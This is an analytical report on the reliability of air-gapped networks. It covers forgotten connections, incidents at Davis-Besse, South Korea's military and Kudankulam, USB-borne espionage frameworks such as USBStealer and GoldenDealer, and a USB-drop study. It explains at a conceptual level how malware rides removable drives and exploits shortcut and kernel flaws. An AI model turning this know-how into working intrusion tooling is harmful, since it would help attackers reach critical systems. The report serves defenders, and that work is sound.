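# How reliable air gaps are against determined intruders

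## What an air gap is and the ways across it

An air gap separates a computer network from every other network, including the internet, so that data enters or leaves only when a person carries it. Armed forces, intelligence services, nuclear plants, factories and holders of important cryptographic keys use air gaps to protect their most critical systems. Most intruders work over a network, often from another country. An air gap prevents this, but other ways in remain, and intruders with enough skill and patience have reached isolated networks more than once. The value of an air gap depends on how difficult those intrusions were and how many other attempts failed.

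The US government's definition of an air gap comes from a glossary by the Committee on National Security Systems (2015), which sets security rules for government systems that handle classified and similar information. The committee copied the entry word for word from Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007), a reference work for internet engineers. Both define an air gap as an interface between two systems at which they "are not connected physically" and "any logical connection is not automated", so data crosses "only manually, under human control". In Shirey's example, two computers are on opposite sides of a room, and a person moves data between them by carrying a disk across.

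A logical connection here is any path by which data from one system reaches the other, with or without a wire. The weekly disk is such a path, and the definition allows it. A network can regularly send and receive data on USB drives and still count as air-gapped, as long as people carry the drives.

People also use the term more loosely. The online entry for *logical perimeter* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), taken from the same committee's glossary, gives "air gap" as a common name for the place where a responsible person reviews what leaves a system. A network with a permanent cable to the outside and a careful reviewer at the end of it would meet this definition but not the stricter one. The stricter definition mentions physical connections but not radio, though few security engineers would accept a network with a working Wi-Fi link as air-gapped. In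 October 2022 the people who write security rules for certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, discussed how to fix this omission. One proposal from Ben Wilson, quoted in a reply by Josefowitz (2022), *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, added the words "or wirelessly".

In this report, an isolated network is one that its owner keeps behind an air gap or believes, sometimes wrongly, to be behind one.

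### What has to cross anyway

An isolated network still needs software updates and spare parts from outside, and when something breaks an engineer comes in, usually with a laptop. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) gives two routine examples from operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment. Staff carry in new firmware, the software built into a device, and carry out log files so that specialists elsewhere can diagnose a fault. Ordinary maintenance therefore moves data out of the network as well as into it. Files also arrive from integrators, the contractors who assemble control systems for a plant's owner.

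Owners could in principle forbid all this, but eliminating USB storage is impractical even in air-gapped plants, according to *New NIST Guide for OT Environments*, a notice from WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities.

The same need arises even where there is hardly any daily business. The domain name system, the internet's directory, translates names into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let a computer check that an answer is genuine. The chain of signatures starts with one key, the root's key-signing key. According to NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies*, this key sits in an air-gapped hardware security module, a device built to hold keys, so people must meet periodically for a formal ceremony in which the device makes new signatures. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025) calls the data passed between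 the two sides a key signing request and a signed key response. Such ceremonies also use removable media, such as USB drives, discs and other storage that people carry. In Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018), written for the internet infrastructure organisation's own signing, an official plugs a blank, labelled flash drive into the ceremony laptop.

So people cross the gap as a matter of routine, and an intruder can often use a crossing that would have taken place anyway.

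### Who uses air gaps, and what they fear

Owners of military and intelligence networks mostly fear theft, because a stolen copy of a document, plan or message does damage even if the original stays where it was. Owners of signing keys share this fear, since anyone who copies a key can forge signatures with it. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) lists many other kinds of data that owners might isolate for this reason, including medical records, trade secrets, fingerprint databases and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Guri, no regulation explicitly requires an air gap, though general security rules in some industries push owners towards one.

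Industrial plants have more to fear from sabotage. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the basic arrangement, the control loop. A sensor measures something physical, such as pressure or speed. A controller compares the reading with the value the operators have set and sends a correction to a valve, breaker, switch or motor. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs one piece of the process. Loops repeat over anything from milliseconds to minutes, and the fastest are too quick for a person to run by hand. Anyone who changes a PLC's program therefore changes what the machine does. The sectors that depend on such equipment include nuclear reactors, dams, chemicals and water supply. Designers build in spare components against breakdowns, but NIST warns that this redundancy may not be enough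 against a deliberate attack. A spare controller that runs the same altered program as the first helps much less than it would after a chance failure.

### Five tasks for an intruder

Nearly all attacks on isolated networks depend on malware, which is software that serves an intruder against the wishes of the computer's owner. Guri, who runs a research laboratory on air gaps at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, divides an attack into infiltration, data collection and exfiltration, the last being the movement of stolen data out of the network. A finer division makes it easier to see where isolation hurts:

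1. **Get in.** A file or device that the intruder controls has to reach some computer on the isolated network.
2. **Get code to run.** Malware on a drive does nothing until a computer executes it. Either a person opens the wrong file, or the malware exploits a flaw in the software that reads the drive. The most useful flaw is a zero-day, one that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, because even a fully updated computer has no patch for it.
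3. **Spread to the right machine.** The computer that accepts a visitor's drive is often not the one that holds the secrets or programs the PLCs. A worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, can cover the distance without anyone steering it.
4. **Receive instructions.** On a connected network, malware contacts its operator within minutes and the operator decides what to do next. Behind an air gap the operator has to wait for the next carrier, or settle everything in advance.
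5. **Get results out.** Stolen data has to make the return journey to a computer that the intruder can reach.

Theft always requires the last task, getting data out, because copied documents are useless to a spy while they remain inside the building. Sending instructions is sometimes unnecessary, since malware can arrive with orders to collect documents. According to Guri, USBCulprit, a tool that researchers discovered in 2020, works roughly this way, searching for common document types and hiding encrypted copies on a USB drive.

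Sabotage needs neither of the last two. The damage happens inside the plant, so the malware doesn't have to send anything out. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, is the famous example. But without communication, the malware has to identify the right equipment and damage it on its own, so somebody must learn the plant's layout, its controllers and their normal settings before the attack starts. Nobody outside can correct the malware if it contains a mistake or the plant replaces a part.

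Guri considers getting data out of an isolated network harder than getting malware in, since the thief has no network link to send it through. If so, isolation protects secrets better than it protects machinery, at least against an intruder who knows the machinery well. This is the main reason to judge air gaps separately against theft and sabotage.

### Four routes across

Intruders have four broad ways of reaching an isolated network or drawing data from it:

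- **A forgotten connection** is a cable, modem or badly configured firewall that joins the network to another one without the owner's knowledge, so that the intruder can come in remotely after all.
- **Carried media** are the drives and discs that staff take back and forth between the isolated network and the connected side, meaning the internet-connected computers where files for the network come from.
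- **Compromised equipment** is hardware or software that someone altered before delivery, so that the owner installs the intruder's code along with the product.
- **Physical signals** are the radio waves, sound, light, heat and changes in power use that a computer gives off, which malware can vary in a pattern to make a covert channel, a way of sending data through something not meant for communication.

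Different routes help an intruder with different tasks. A forgotten connection can serve for all of them, though strictly speaking it means there was no air gap. A USB drive can bring in malware and instructions and take data out, but only as often as someone carries it. Compromised equipment gets the intruder in and often gets code running, but it gives the intruder no way to receive anything back. Physical signals are mostly used for the last step, getting data out. SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026), a report on one of the newest laboratory methods, stresses that the technique requires malware already on the target machine and provides no way to put it there. It also notes that air-gap attacks outside the laboratory often use USB drives.

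People play a part in most of these routes. Forgotten connections tend to begin with someone who wanted to avoid a trip. NIST's guide mentions that remote sites in large control systems often have a separate dial-up or wide-area link so that operators can diagnose and repair equipment from a distance. Someone has to carry media across the gap, and that person may be witting (aware of the attack) or unwitting. Altered equipment needs someone to order, install and trust it. Guri also includes employees whom an intruder tricks by email or telephone into giving up their passwords. A physical signal needs a receiver within range, which could be a phone in an employee's pocket.

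In November 2026 the head of the Indian Air Force, Ashutosh Dixit, told a security conference that because the force's networks are air-gapped, "people cannot do cyber attack on that", and that adversaries were turning to insiders instead. The remarks, reported in Free Press Journal's *‘Espionage, Not Honey Trap’*, came during the trial of an Indian officer on charges of passing secrets to a suspected Pakistani agent. Dixit is right about insiders, but they undercut his first claim, since an insider with a USB drive can carry out a cyber attack on an air-gapped network.

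### What reliability means

A count of known attacks is a weak answer to Dixit. Guri refers to more than 17 known malicious frameworks, or sets of attack tools, that appear to target data on air-gapped networks. One is Agent.btz, a worm that infected classified US military networks. Air gaps have failed, as has every other security measure used widely for long enough, but the count is little help in estimating how often they fail. Nobody has published the number of isolated networks in the world or the number of failed attempts on them, and the count omits undetected intrusions.

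An air gap's reliability also depends on the opponent. The Committee on National Security Systems' definition of an "advanced persistent threat" describes a determined intruder well. Such an adversary has great expertise and resources, combines computer attacks with physical ones and deception, returns to the same target over a long period, and adapts when the defender resists. No barrier will hold forever against this kind of intruder, just as no safe will hold forever against burglars. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes of work it takes to open them.

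Reliability in this sense is what a barrier adds to the intruder's difficulties, and an air gap can add four kinds:

- **Cost.** Attacks over the internet are cheap to repeat. Guri cites the 2023 breach of MOVEit, a file-transfer product, in which a single flaw led to losses at over 200 organisations and exposed the data of an estimated 17.5 million people. Nobody can attack 200 isolated networks that way, because each needs its own drive, recruit or altered part.
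- **Delay.** Each exchange of commands and results may have to wait until somebody next carries a drive across.
- **Risk of exposure.** A recruited employee can confess, and a drive left behind is physical evidence. An intruder at a keyboard abroad runs neither risk.
- **Loss of control.** Malware that cannot contact its operator may spread too far, or stop at an obstacle that a person would have got round in a minute.

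An owner can make the intruder's tasks harder, and the measures that NIST recommends for portable media match those tasks fairly well. Accepting only drives that the plant owns and has scanned makes it harder to get in. Switching off Autorun, a feature that can start a program when somebody inserts a drive, removes one easy way of getting code to run. Write-protecting a drive that only needs to deliver files prevents it from being used to carry data out. An alert at every insertion makes discovery more likely. Plants differ in how closely they follow these recommendations, so two networks that both meet the glossary's definition can differ a great deal in how hard they are to enter.

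## Networks believed isolated that were connected

An intruder who finds a forgotten connection into an isolated network can work remotely, with no drive and nobody on the spot.

### How a gap disappears

Organizations almost always lose an air gap unintentionally, when someone adds a connection for a sensible reason and the people who depend on the gap never hear about it.

The connection is often a computer with two network cards, one for the isolated network and one for the office network. Plants install these computers so that managers can see production figures at their desks. The owner can configure the computer not to pass traffic between the cards, but this helps little once an intruder controls it from the office side, because the intruder can then use both cards.

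Other links are meant to be temporary. An engineer plugs in a cable to download an update, or a contractor gets a line for the length of a job, and afterwards nobody is responsible for removing it. A modem that a supplier installed for remote repairs can stay in its cabinet for years after the contract ends. Wireless adapters are even easier to miss because they have no cable. A maintenance laptop can connect the office and control networks if it is on the office Wi-Fi while plugged into a controller.

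A firewall examines traffic between two networks and blocks whatever its rules forbid. Even a strict one isn't an air gap under the US government's definition, because a cable still connects the networks, but some owners treat it as one. A firewall also can't block traffic that comes in by another line.

A network diagram shows what its author knew when drawing it, so it will usually leave out a cable that someone added later. A policy against outside lines is no better evidence of isolation, because it records only what staff are supposed to do. Even the list of computers may be wrong, and nobody can draw the connections of a computer that is missing from it. A 2020 audit of South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, which designs the country's weapons, found that 35% of its research and testing PCs were unregistered, according to Yang, in *Korea Institute of Science and Technology PC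 35%... Unregistered 'Ghost PCs'*.

Inspectors have to look for such links in the equipment instead of the paperwork. They follow each cable to its other end, count the network cards in each machine and look for radios and phone lines. They can also record traffic for a few weeks and check it for addresses that don't belong there. *Analysis of vulnerabilities and Breaches in a network separation environment* (Choe and Lee, 2021) recommends frequent checks of every point where two networks meet, along with traffic analysis and real-time scanning. Frequency matters because a new link can appear the day after an inspection. In its *Roadmap for Vulnerability Reporting, Remediation and Disclosure* (2026), South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee criticises the country's official security checks as mostly one-off and static.

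### McGurk's count

The best-known measurement comes from Sean McGurk, who directed the US Department of Homeland Security's centre for responding to cyber incidents. In May 2011 he told a congressional hearing that, in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his department had never found a control network that was separate from the company's office network (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011). The assessors found 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

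These figures are strong evidence that connections were normal in American industry at the time, but weaker evidence about air gaps. Companies volunteered for the assessments, and some asked for help because an intruder was already inside. The figures also don't distinguish companies that claimed to have an air gap from those that had never wanted one. And McGurk was counting links to the office network rather than to the internet itself, although office networks are usually connected to the internet. The average may have risen or fallen a lot in the fifteen years since.

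A partial clean-up of the 11 links achieves little, because any link left in place keeps the network connected. Suppose an inspection has a 90% chance of finding each link, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 11 is 0.9^11, or about 31%. An owner who removed every link found would still have a connected network about two times in three.

### Davis-Besse, 2003

Slammer was a worm that exploited a flaw in SQL Server 2000, a Microsoft database program. It had no particular target. Each infected server sent out copies, less than 400 bytes long, to random addresses, and any unpatched server that received one began doing the same. On 25 January 2003 it reached Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio that the company FirstEnergy operated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notice to plant operators, NRC (2003), traces the route:

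1. The worm infected a server at a consultant's company, which supplied FirstEnergy with software.
2. It travelled down a T1 line, a leased telephone line for data, into FirstEnergy's corporate network. The corporate firewall blocked this type of traffic, but the consultant's line came in behind the firewall.
3. It crossed from the corporate network to the plant network. The two had a link with no firewall on it.

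The copies flooded the plant network until its computers could no longer communicate. By 4:50 p.m. operators had lost the safety parameter display system, which stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, for 6 hours and 9 minutes. CBS News reported that operators use these systems to monitor pressure and temperature during an accident, though the commission did not formally class them as safety equipment.

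No accident was under way, and the reactor had been out of operation since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the reactor vessel head. The display system also had an analogue backup, which the worm could not affect. OODA Loop (2003), a security news site, reported that staff had believed the network's firewall was protecting it.

Eleven months earlier, in February 2002, the commission had issued an order that alerted plants to outside connections that bypass their defences. FirstEnergy's information technology staff dealt with the order but didn't tell the engineers who ran the plant's computers. Those engineers also hadn't heard of the patch that Microsoft had released in July 2002 to fix the flaw. Afterwards the company began to document every external connection and put a firewall between the plant and corporate networks.

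The network that Slammer entered at Davis-Besse had never been isolated, though the case is often cited as a failure of isolation. The control and protection systems kept working. OODA Loop (2003) later reported that Commission rules required safety-related systems to be isolated or to have send-only links. Because Slammer spread at random, the case is weak evidence of how well those systems would have withstood a deliberate attack. It does show that a hidden link can let in an attack that nobody aimed at the plant.

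### South Korea's military intranet, 2016

South Korea's military had a determined opponent and kept its intranet separate from the internet. In 2008 a defence ministry spokesman said this separation made the ministry's system "hacker-proof", according to *Defense Ministry's Cyber Network Is Hacker-Proof* (Ha, 2008).

Eight years later, military prosecutors concluded, a group presumed to be North Korean first broke into the company that supplied the military's antivirus software. According to Choi in *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies*, the hackers studied the software's source code and its certificates, the digital credentials that a computer uses to decide which programs to trust. They then entered the ministry's antivirus relay server on the internet side, which was valuable to control because it distributed files to other computers. At the Defense Integrated Data Center,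 which brought together information from the army, navy and air force, they found a connection between the internet and the intranet and used it to spread malware to intranet servers and PCs.

According to Choe and Lee, the intrusion lasted seven weeks, from 4 August to 22 September 2016. The malware infected about 3,200 computers, 700 of them linked to the intranet, and Arab Times reported that a computer used by the defence minister was infected. In October a member of parliament's defence committee still thought that the hackers had probably stolen nothing sensitive from the intranet, because the hacked server had no direct connection to it, according to Security Affairs' *South Korea's military cyber command was hacked last month*. By December the ministry said that the hackers had apparently entered the intranet and might have compromised classified material. Stars and Stripes' *N. Korea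 denies involvement in cyberattack against South's military* (2016) reported North Korea's denial.

A year later, the lawmaker Rhee Cheol-hee said that the hackers had taken 235 gigabytes of data. Choe and Lee put the figure at more than 170 gigabytes. Rhee said the stolen data included nearly 300 confidential documents, among them a plan to remove North Korea's leader in a war. Choe (2017), in *North Korean Hackers Stole U.S.-South Korean War Plans, Lawmaker Says*, adds that the military still could not catalogue nearly 80% of the data. The ministry would not confirm what the files contained.

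Accounts differ on how the two networks came to be joined. Rhee blamed "a simple mistake" in which nobody removed a connector between the intranet and the internet after maintenance work, SBS News' *North Korea 'hacked' Seoul's plans to kill Kim Jong-un* reported. Investigators also described an accidental link during maintenance, according to a New York Times report reprinted by Proto Thema. The government, however, sued the network's contractor and the antivirus supplier for 5 billion won, claiming that they had failed to keep the networks separate when they built them, and lost in 2020. Choe and Lee instead describe a flaw in the system that passed data between the networks.

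How the connection arose affects whether an inspection would have found it. A yearly check could easily miss a connector left behind in the summer, but it should find a fault present since construction. If the weak point was an approved data transfer system, an inspector might have seen it and passed it. In each case the hackers worked remotely throughout and could send out far more data than a courier would normally carry on a drive. Kim and Park (2017), in *A Study on the hacking countermeasures in Military security*, urged the armed forces to give up their "blind faith" in the internal network and to tighten control over connection points and outside contractors.

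### Kudankulam, 2019

At Kudankulam, India's largest nuclear power plant, the air gap may have held. On 4 September 2019 India's computer emergency team told the plant's operator, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, about malware in its systems. The public learned of it from social media in late October. Plant officials responded that a cyber attack on the control system was "not possible". A day later the operator admitted that malware had infected a computer on the internet-connected administrative network, as The Hindu's *NPCIL admits malware attack at Kudankulam Nuclear Power Plant* reported. The malware was Dtrack, which security researchers linked to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. On 4 November the plant still described its critical systems as "air-gapped and impossible to hack", in a press release quoted in Morgan Lewis' *India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Endures Cyberattack*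 (2019).

Most of the evidence that the intruders stayed out of plant control comes from the operator and the government. The Department of Atomic Energy (2023) later repeated that the control system has no connection to the administrative network or any other external one. Better support comes from a critic, Pukhraj Singh, a former analyst at an Indian intelligence agency who had warned the authorities and then publicised the breach. He said the intruders had reached the domain controller, the server that manages logins for a whole network, which would make the breach much larger than one infected PC. But he too placed the breach in the administrative network, as The Wire's *As Officials Deny Reports of Cyber Attack, What's Going on at Kudankulam* reported.

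The intruders probably didn't reach the controls, but it is unclear whether they tried. Samuel and Sharma (2019) write in *Kudankulam* that the operation appears to have been espionage, and the office network may have held everything the spies wanted. If they never tried to cross the air gap, the incident didn't test it. Even if they did try, the plant had evidence about only one intruder at most, which couldn't support the claim that it was "impossible to hack" for every future intruder.

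Samuel and Sharma also explain why the office network matters even if the air gap holds. Its records of staff, suppliers and purchases could help an intruder write convincing emails to an engineer or contractor who has access to the controls. The records could also be useful elsewhere, since Russia has supplied the same type of reactor to five other countries, including Iran. Files linked to Kudankulam leaked again in July 2026, and a minister said the breach had nothing to do with nuclear safety, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Kudankulam Cyber Breach Didn't Expose Sensitive Data* (2026). That may be true of the reactor's controls, but a patient intruder could still learn more from the files than the minister's statement suggests.

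### Is the industrial air gap a myth?

Eric Byres, a control-system security engineer, argued in the early 2010s that modern plants cannot stay isolated. They need a steady supply of patches, program changes and production data, so somebody will always provide a way in. If the owner cuts the network cable, staff will bring the same files on laptops and USB drives, which can also carry malware. Owners who believe in an air gap neglect the defences behind it. Byres thought they should admit that connections exist and guard them.

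McGurk's count supports the first step of this argument, and the pressure to connect isolated networks remains. South Korean military policy still relies on physical separation ten years after the theft, but future military communications will have to move towards internet-based services, according to *Network-Separated Security and Traffic-Governance Architecture* (2026).

Defenders of air gaps can reply that Davis-Besse and the South Korean intranet had no gap where the intruder came in, so neither case shows a gap failing. Choe and Lee similarly blame breaches of separated networks on management, not on the separation technology. The reply is true of both cases, but if any network entered remotely is by definition not air-gapped, no remote intrusion could ever count against air gaps. Choe and Lee also accept that moving data between a work network and the internet unavoidably creates points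 of contact, which is close to what Byres said.

Byres argues that an owner should hardly trust a claim that a network is isolated until someone has checked. His opponents address how well isolation works where it exists, a separate question that the cases in this section can't settle.

The reliability of air gaps depends on both how many supposedly isolated networks are connected and how often intruders cross real gaps. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of supposedly isolated networks have a hidden link, and that a determined intruder gets into 80% of those but only 10% of the truly isolated ones. The intruder then gets into 31% of all the networks, 24% through hidden links and 7% across real gaps. If the actual numbers are similar, owners would prevent more intrusions by finding and removing hidden links than by making real gaps harder to cross.

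## How a USB drive carries commands in and data out

An isolated network with no hidden link still exchanges files with the outside world on USB drives, and an intruder in another country can use those drives without touching them. In the fullest comparison of malware built for this purpose, the Slovak security company ESET (2021) examined all 17 frameworks publicly known by then, the oldest about fifteen years old, and judged that advanced persistent threats were behind every one.

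All 17 frameworks ran on Windows, used USB drives to cross the gap and did some kind of spying. At least 13 relied on shortcut (LNK) files, which are small Windows files that point to another file, or on autorun files, which the Autorun feature reads. ESET found no framework that used radio, sound or any other physical signal.

Some of this uniformity comes from how ESET chose its cases. It counted only malware with a hidden way for the isolated computer and the attacker to communicate. A program that went in on a drive, broke a machine and sent nothing back would not have qualified, so the finding that every framework spied is weak evidence of how common sabotage is. ESET also had no samples of three of the frameworks and knew them only from leaked CIA documents called Vault 7.

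### Who handles the drive

Most of the 17 are what ESET calls connected frameworks. The intruder first infects an internet-connected computer by ordinary means, such as an email with a malicious attachment. When someone inserts a USB drive into that computer, the malware hides malicious files on the drive. An employee later plugs the drive into a computer on the isolated network, unaware of the files, so the intruder can run the whole operation remotely.

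An offline framework uses no internet-connected computer. Someone on site prepares the drive, gets the malware running on the isolated computer and collects the stolen files afterwards. ESET found these frameworks to be rarer, probably because the intruder has to find a person willing to take the risk. But the intruder doesn't have to guess which office computer or drive will lead to the isolated network.

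### Three ways to start the malware

In ESET's scheme, either a software flaw starts the malware automatically, a deceived user starts it, or a helper starts it on purpose.

The best-known flaw let a specially made shortcut run a program as soon as someone opened the drive to view its contents, even with Autorun switched off. Stuxnet made this flaw famous in 2010, but Kaspersky's *A Fanny Equation* describes a 2008 worm, Fanny, that had already used it. In the decade before ESET's study, Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts. But a fix helps an isolated computer only after someone carries it across, and many owners are slow to do so because they assume no attacker can reach the machine.

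An attack made public in November 2026, about two months after developers had fixed the flaw behind it, needed even less from the user. Z3r0n37 and Alberto247, two researchers at the Italian company Drivesec, took over a Linux computer by plugging in a crafted USB device (*usb2shell*, 2026). When someone connects a storage device, the kernel (the core of the operating system) automatically requests information about the device's features. For one of these features, the kernel used the lengths given in the device's reply without checking them. A device that gave false lengths could read up to 64 bytes of the kernel's memory and change a single byte. The researchers used this limited access to gain the ability to run any command with full administrator rights. Nobody had to log in, open a file or click on anything, so a locked screen would not have stopped the attack.

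The attack requires someone to bring the device to a USB port on a computer running kernel version 6.5 or later without the September fix. The Hacker News' *USB2Shell Linux Kernel Flaw Lets Malicious USB Devices Gain Root Access* (2026) reports that the researchers tried it on one test machine, where it did not always work, and that nobody has found it in a real attack. A failed attempt did not crash the machine, so an attacker could try again. The researchers used a small programmable gadget instead of a normal flash drive, so malware on an office computer probably couldn't turn an employee's own drive into such a device. The attack would therefore suit a helper on site better than a connected framework.

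Even so, usb2shell is a reason not to treat ESET's finding that every framework targeted Windows as evidence that an isolated Linux machine is safe from a USB drive. The finding describes only what attackers had built, or what researchers had noticed, by 2021. An isolated Linux machine updated once a year could be exposed to the usb2shell flaw well into 2027.

Attackers without a flaw to exploit have to deceive someone, usually by disguising the malware as a file the user already wants to open. Kruglov, Kopeytsev and Snegirev (2023), in *Common TTPs of attacks against industrial organizations. Implants for gathering data*, describe a careful version, which they discovered in April 2022. Kaspersky (2023), their employer, places the attacks in Eastern Europe. Malware on the connected side first recorded the names of the files on every drive that staff plugged in. The attackers apparently studied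 these lists for some time before choosing which drives to infect. On a chosen drive, the malware hid a real document and replaced it with a shortcut of the same name. Clicking the shortcut started the malware, which then opened the real document, as the user expected, and removed most of its own traces from the drive.

Shortcut files remain popular with attackers. *Nation-state actors and cybercrime gangs abuse malicious .lnk files for espionage* (Paganini, 2025) reported that at least 11 state-sponsored groups had used them, though not only on USB drives. Ordinary criminals also still spread malware on USB drives. *Microsoft finds USB worm that steals cryptocurrency through clipboard hijacking and Tor* (Constantin, 2026) described a worm active since February, and *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (Kaspersky, 2026) reported the return of an old one in November.

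The third way to start malware is for someone to run it by hand, which requires no flaw or trick. USBCulprit, the document-stealing tool from 2020, does not start automatically when someone inserts the drive, so the researchers who analysed it believed a human handler was meant to run it, according to SecurityWeek.

### Will people plug in a stranger's drive?

Connected frameworks use drives that employees already own and trust. An intruder who supplies the drive must persuade someone to plug it in. The best-known study of how often this works took place on a university campus.

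For *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016), Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues dropped 297 USB drives at the University of Illinois in the last week of April 2015. They had planned to drop 300, with five types of drive at each of 30 places and two times of day. One type had keys attached, another had keys and a return address, a third was labelled "confidential", a fourth was labelled "final exam solutions", and the last had no label. The places included car parks, corridors, classrooms and pavements. Each drive held web pages named to look like ordinary files. Opening one on an internet-connected computer loaded an image from the researchers' server, so the researchers could tell that someone had opened the file. The drives ran no code.

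People took 290 of the drives (98%) and opened files on 135 (45%). Some may have plugged in a drive without opening anything, so the share plugged in is between 45% and 98%. Someone connected the first drive within six minutes, and the median delay was 6.9 hours. The tempting labels made little difference. Finders opened files on 50% of each type, compared with 45% of unlabelled drives. They opened files on only 29% of drives with a return address, perhaps because they had another way to reach the owner, but with so few drives the difference could also be chance.

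In a survey by Tischer and colleagues, 68% of respondents said they had wanted to find the drive's owner, and 18% said they had been curious. Five respondents tried to protect their own equipment by using a university computer or sacrificing a personal machine. Using a university computer would have helped an intruder who wanted to get into the university's network.

These numbers are more than ten years old and come from students and staff who had no particular reason to expect an attack. Opening a web page is also a smaller step than running malware. People at a guarded site with strict rules should do much better, but even a tenfold improvement may not be enough. At a tenth of the Illinois rate, or 4.5%, an intruder who dropped 20 drives would have about a 60% chance that someone would open at least one, if each finder acted independently. But each drive left in the car park is also a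 chance for the guards to notice that something is wrong.

A drive addressed to one person draws less attention. *警惕！这个看似平常的操作，为何酿成泄密大祸？* (2026), a warning from 保密观, a Chinese outlet on protecting state secrets, describes a foreign intelligence agency that posed as an online shop and mailed an employee a USB drive as a customer gift. The employee plugged it into a work computer, which gave the agency access to the organisation's internal network. The outlet gives no date or technical evidence, so the story is weaker support than the Illinois experiment, though the method is plausible.

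### One round trip

Once the malware is running on both sides, the drive becomes a slow postal service between them. ESET's *Sednit espionage group attacking air gapped networks* (2014) follows the post step by step. Sednit, better known as Fancy Bear, had used a tool called USBStealer against government institutions in Eastern Europe since about 2005. In the simplest case, one drive goes back and forth between an infected office computer and an isolated one:

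1. **First visit to the office computer.** The malware hides a copy of itself on the drive, along with a marker showing that this drive visits an internet-connected machine.
2. **First visit to the isolated computer.** The malware installs itself, if Autorun is switched on, and writes the computer's name on the drive. It also searches the computer for certain files, mainly encryption keys, and gathers copies in a local folder.
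3. **Second visit to the office computer.** The operators learn the name of the isolated computer and put encrypted commands for it on the drive.
4. **Second visit to the isolated computer.** The malware copies the gathered files onto the drive and then carries out the commands.
5. **Third visit to the office computer.** The operators collect the files.

The operators could tell the malware to list recently changed files, copy files that matched a pattern, or run another program. ESET thinks they probably asked for the list first and then chose files from it, which takes another round trip of the USB drive.

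The computing takes a few seconds, and the rest of the time is spent waiting for someone to carry the drive between networks, which the operators can't speed up by writing better malware. Suppose an employee uses the drive in the office every Monday and on the isolated network every Tuesday. If the malware gets onto the drive on the first Monday, the first commands run eight days later, and the first stolen files reach the operators after two weeks. If the operators start by requesting a list of files, the ones they choose from it arrive after three weeks. With one trip a month instead of one a week, the same sequence takes about three months.

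The number of exchanges therefore matters much more than it does on a connected network. An intruder with a live connection may type twenty commands in an afternoon, each depending on the answer to the last. If a drive carries the commands and answers once a week, twenty such exchanges take twenty weeks. More drives can shorten the wait, and USBStealer took advantage of this by saving files it couldn't copy for the next marked drive. A drive that is plugged in too briefly can also waste a trip. With a later tool, GoldenDealer, the office computer contacted the operators' server only every 30 minutes, so an employee could remove the drive before new instructions had arrived.

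Storage space can also limit how much a drive carries. Fanny kept its commands and results in a hidden area of about one megabyte, and Kaspersky called the method "extremely slow". At that size, moving the 235 gigabytes that a lawmaker said hackers took from South Korea's military would have required about 235,000 trips. Tools that use ordinary hidden folders can use all of the drive's free space, though a drive that suddenly fills up may make its owner suspicious.

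About half of the 17 frameworks ESET studied accepted no commands, so they never had to wait for any. They carried fixed orders, usually to gather certain kinds of files, and data could travel only outwards. The developers of such a tool have to know in advance what they want. Even USBStealer, which did accept commands, had a built-in list of file names so obscure that ESET found hardly any trace of them on the internet, so Sednit must have known a lot about its targets' software before anyone plugged in the first drive.

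Two-way frameworks let the operators correct a mistake or follow up a discovery, but ESET found that most accepted only a few simple commands, such as stealing files that match a pattern or running a program from the drive. The command to run a program is powerful because the operators can write any program they want. But the program has to work without help on a computer they have never seen, and they learn whether it did only when the drive comes back.

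### Which reports show an isolated network entered

Owning a tool for crossing air gaps does not prove that a group has crossed one. Malware recovered from an isolated computer would be good evidence, as would stolen files that could only have come from one, but most public reports have neither.

The most detailed recent case involves GoldenJackal, a spying group that nobody has firmly tied to a country. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) announced that the company had detected the group's tools at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in August and September 2019, and again in July 2021. The 2019 set included GoldenDealer, a program designed to run on both sides of the gap. It put one mark on a USB drive when the drive was in a connected computer and another when it was in an isolated one, and passed messages only on drives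 that had both marks. It sent out a description of the isolated computer, including its users and the programs running on it, and brought in new programs, which it ran without any further click.

ESET had to infer part of this operation. It never found out how the attackers first got into the embassy's computers, and it never saw the worm that must have put GoldenDealer onto the drives or the program that must have copied documents from the isolated computer. It did see another tool on the connected computer, which collected files from drives and sent them to the attackers. The group clearly meant to reach isolated computers at the embassy, and both computers would have read from and written to the drives as described, but the published evidence comes only from the connected side.

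The second campaign, against a government organisation in an EU country from May 2022 to March 2024, is weaker evidence that the group crossed an air gap. The group used a new set of tools that could spread by USB drive, collect documents and send them out through email or Google Drive. ESET notes that the tool for spreading by USB drive could be used against isolated systems but was not built specifically for that purpose. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* went further than the research, reporting that hackers had stolen data from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times.

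A simpler kind of theft needs no malware on the isolated network, so ESET's count leaves it out. One of the newer tools sat on an infected computer and copied interesting documents from any USB drive plugged into it. If an employee had used that drive to bring documents out of an isolated network, the attackers would get them. 保密观 describes a real case in which a Chinese official plugged a drive with classified material into an internet-connected computer and intruders took nine files from it.

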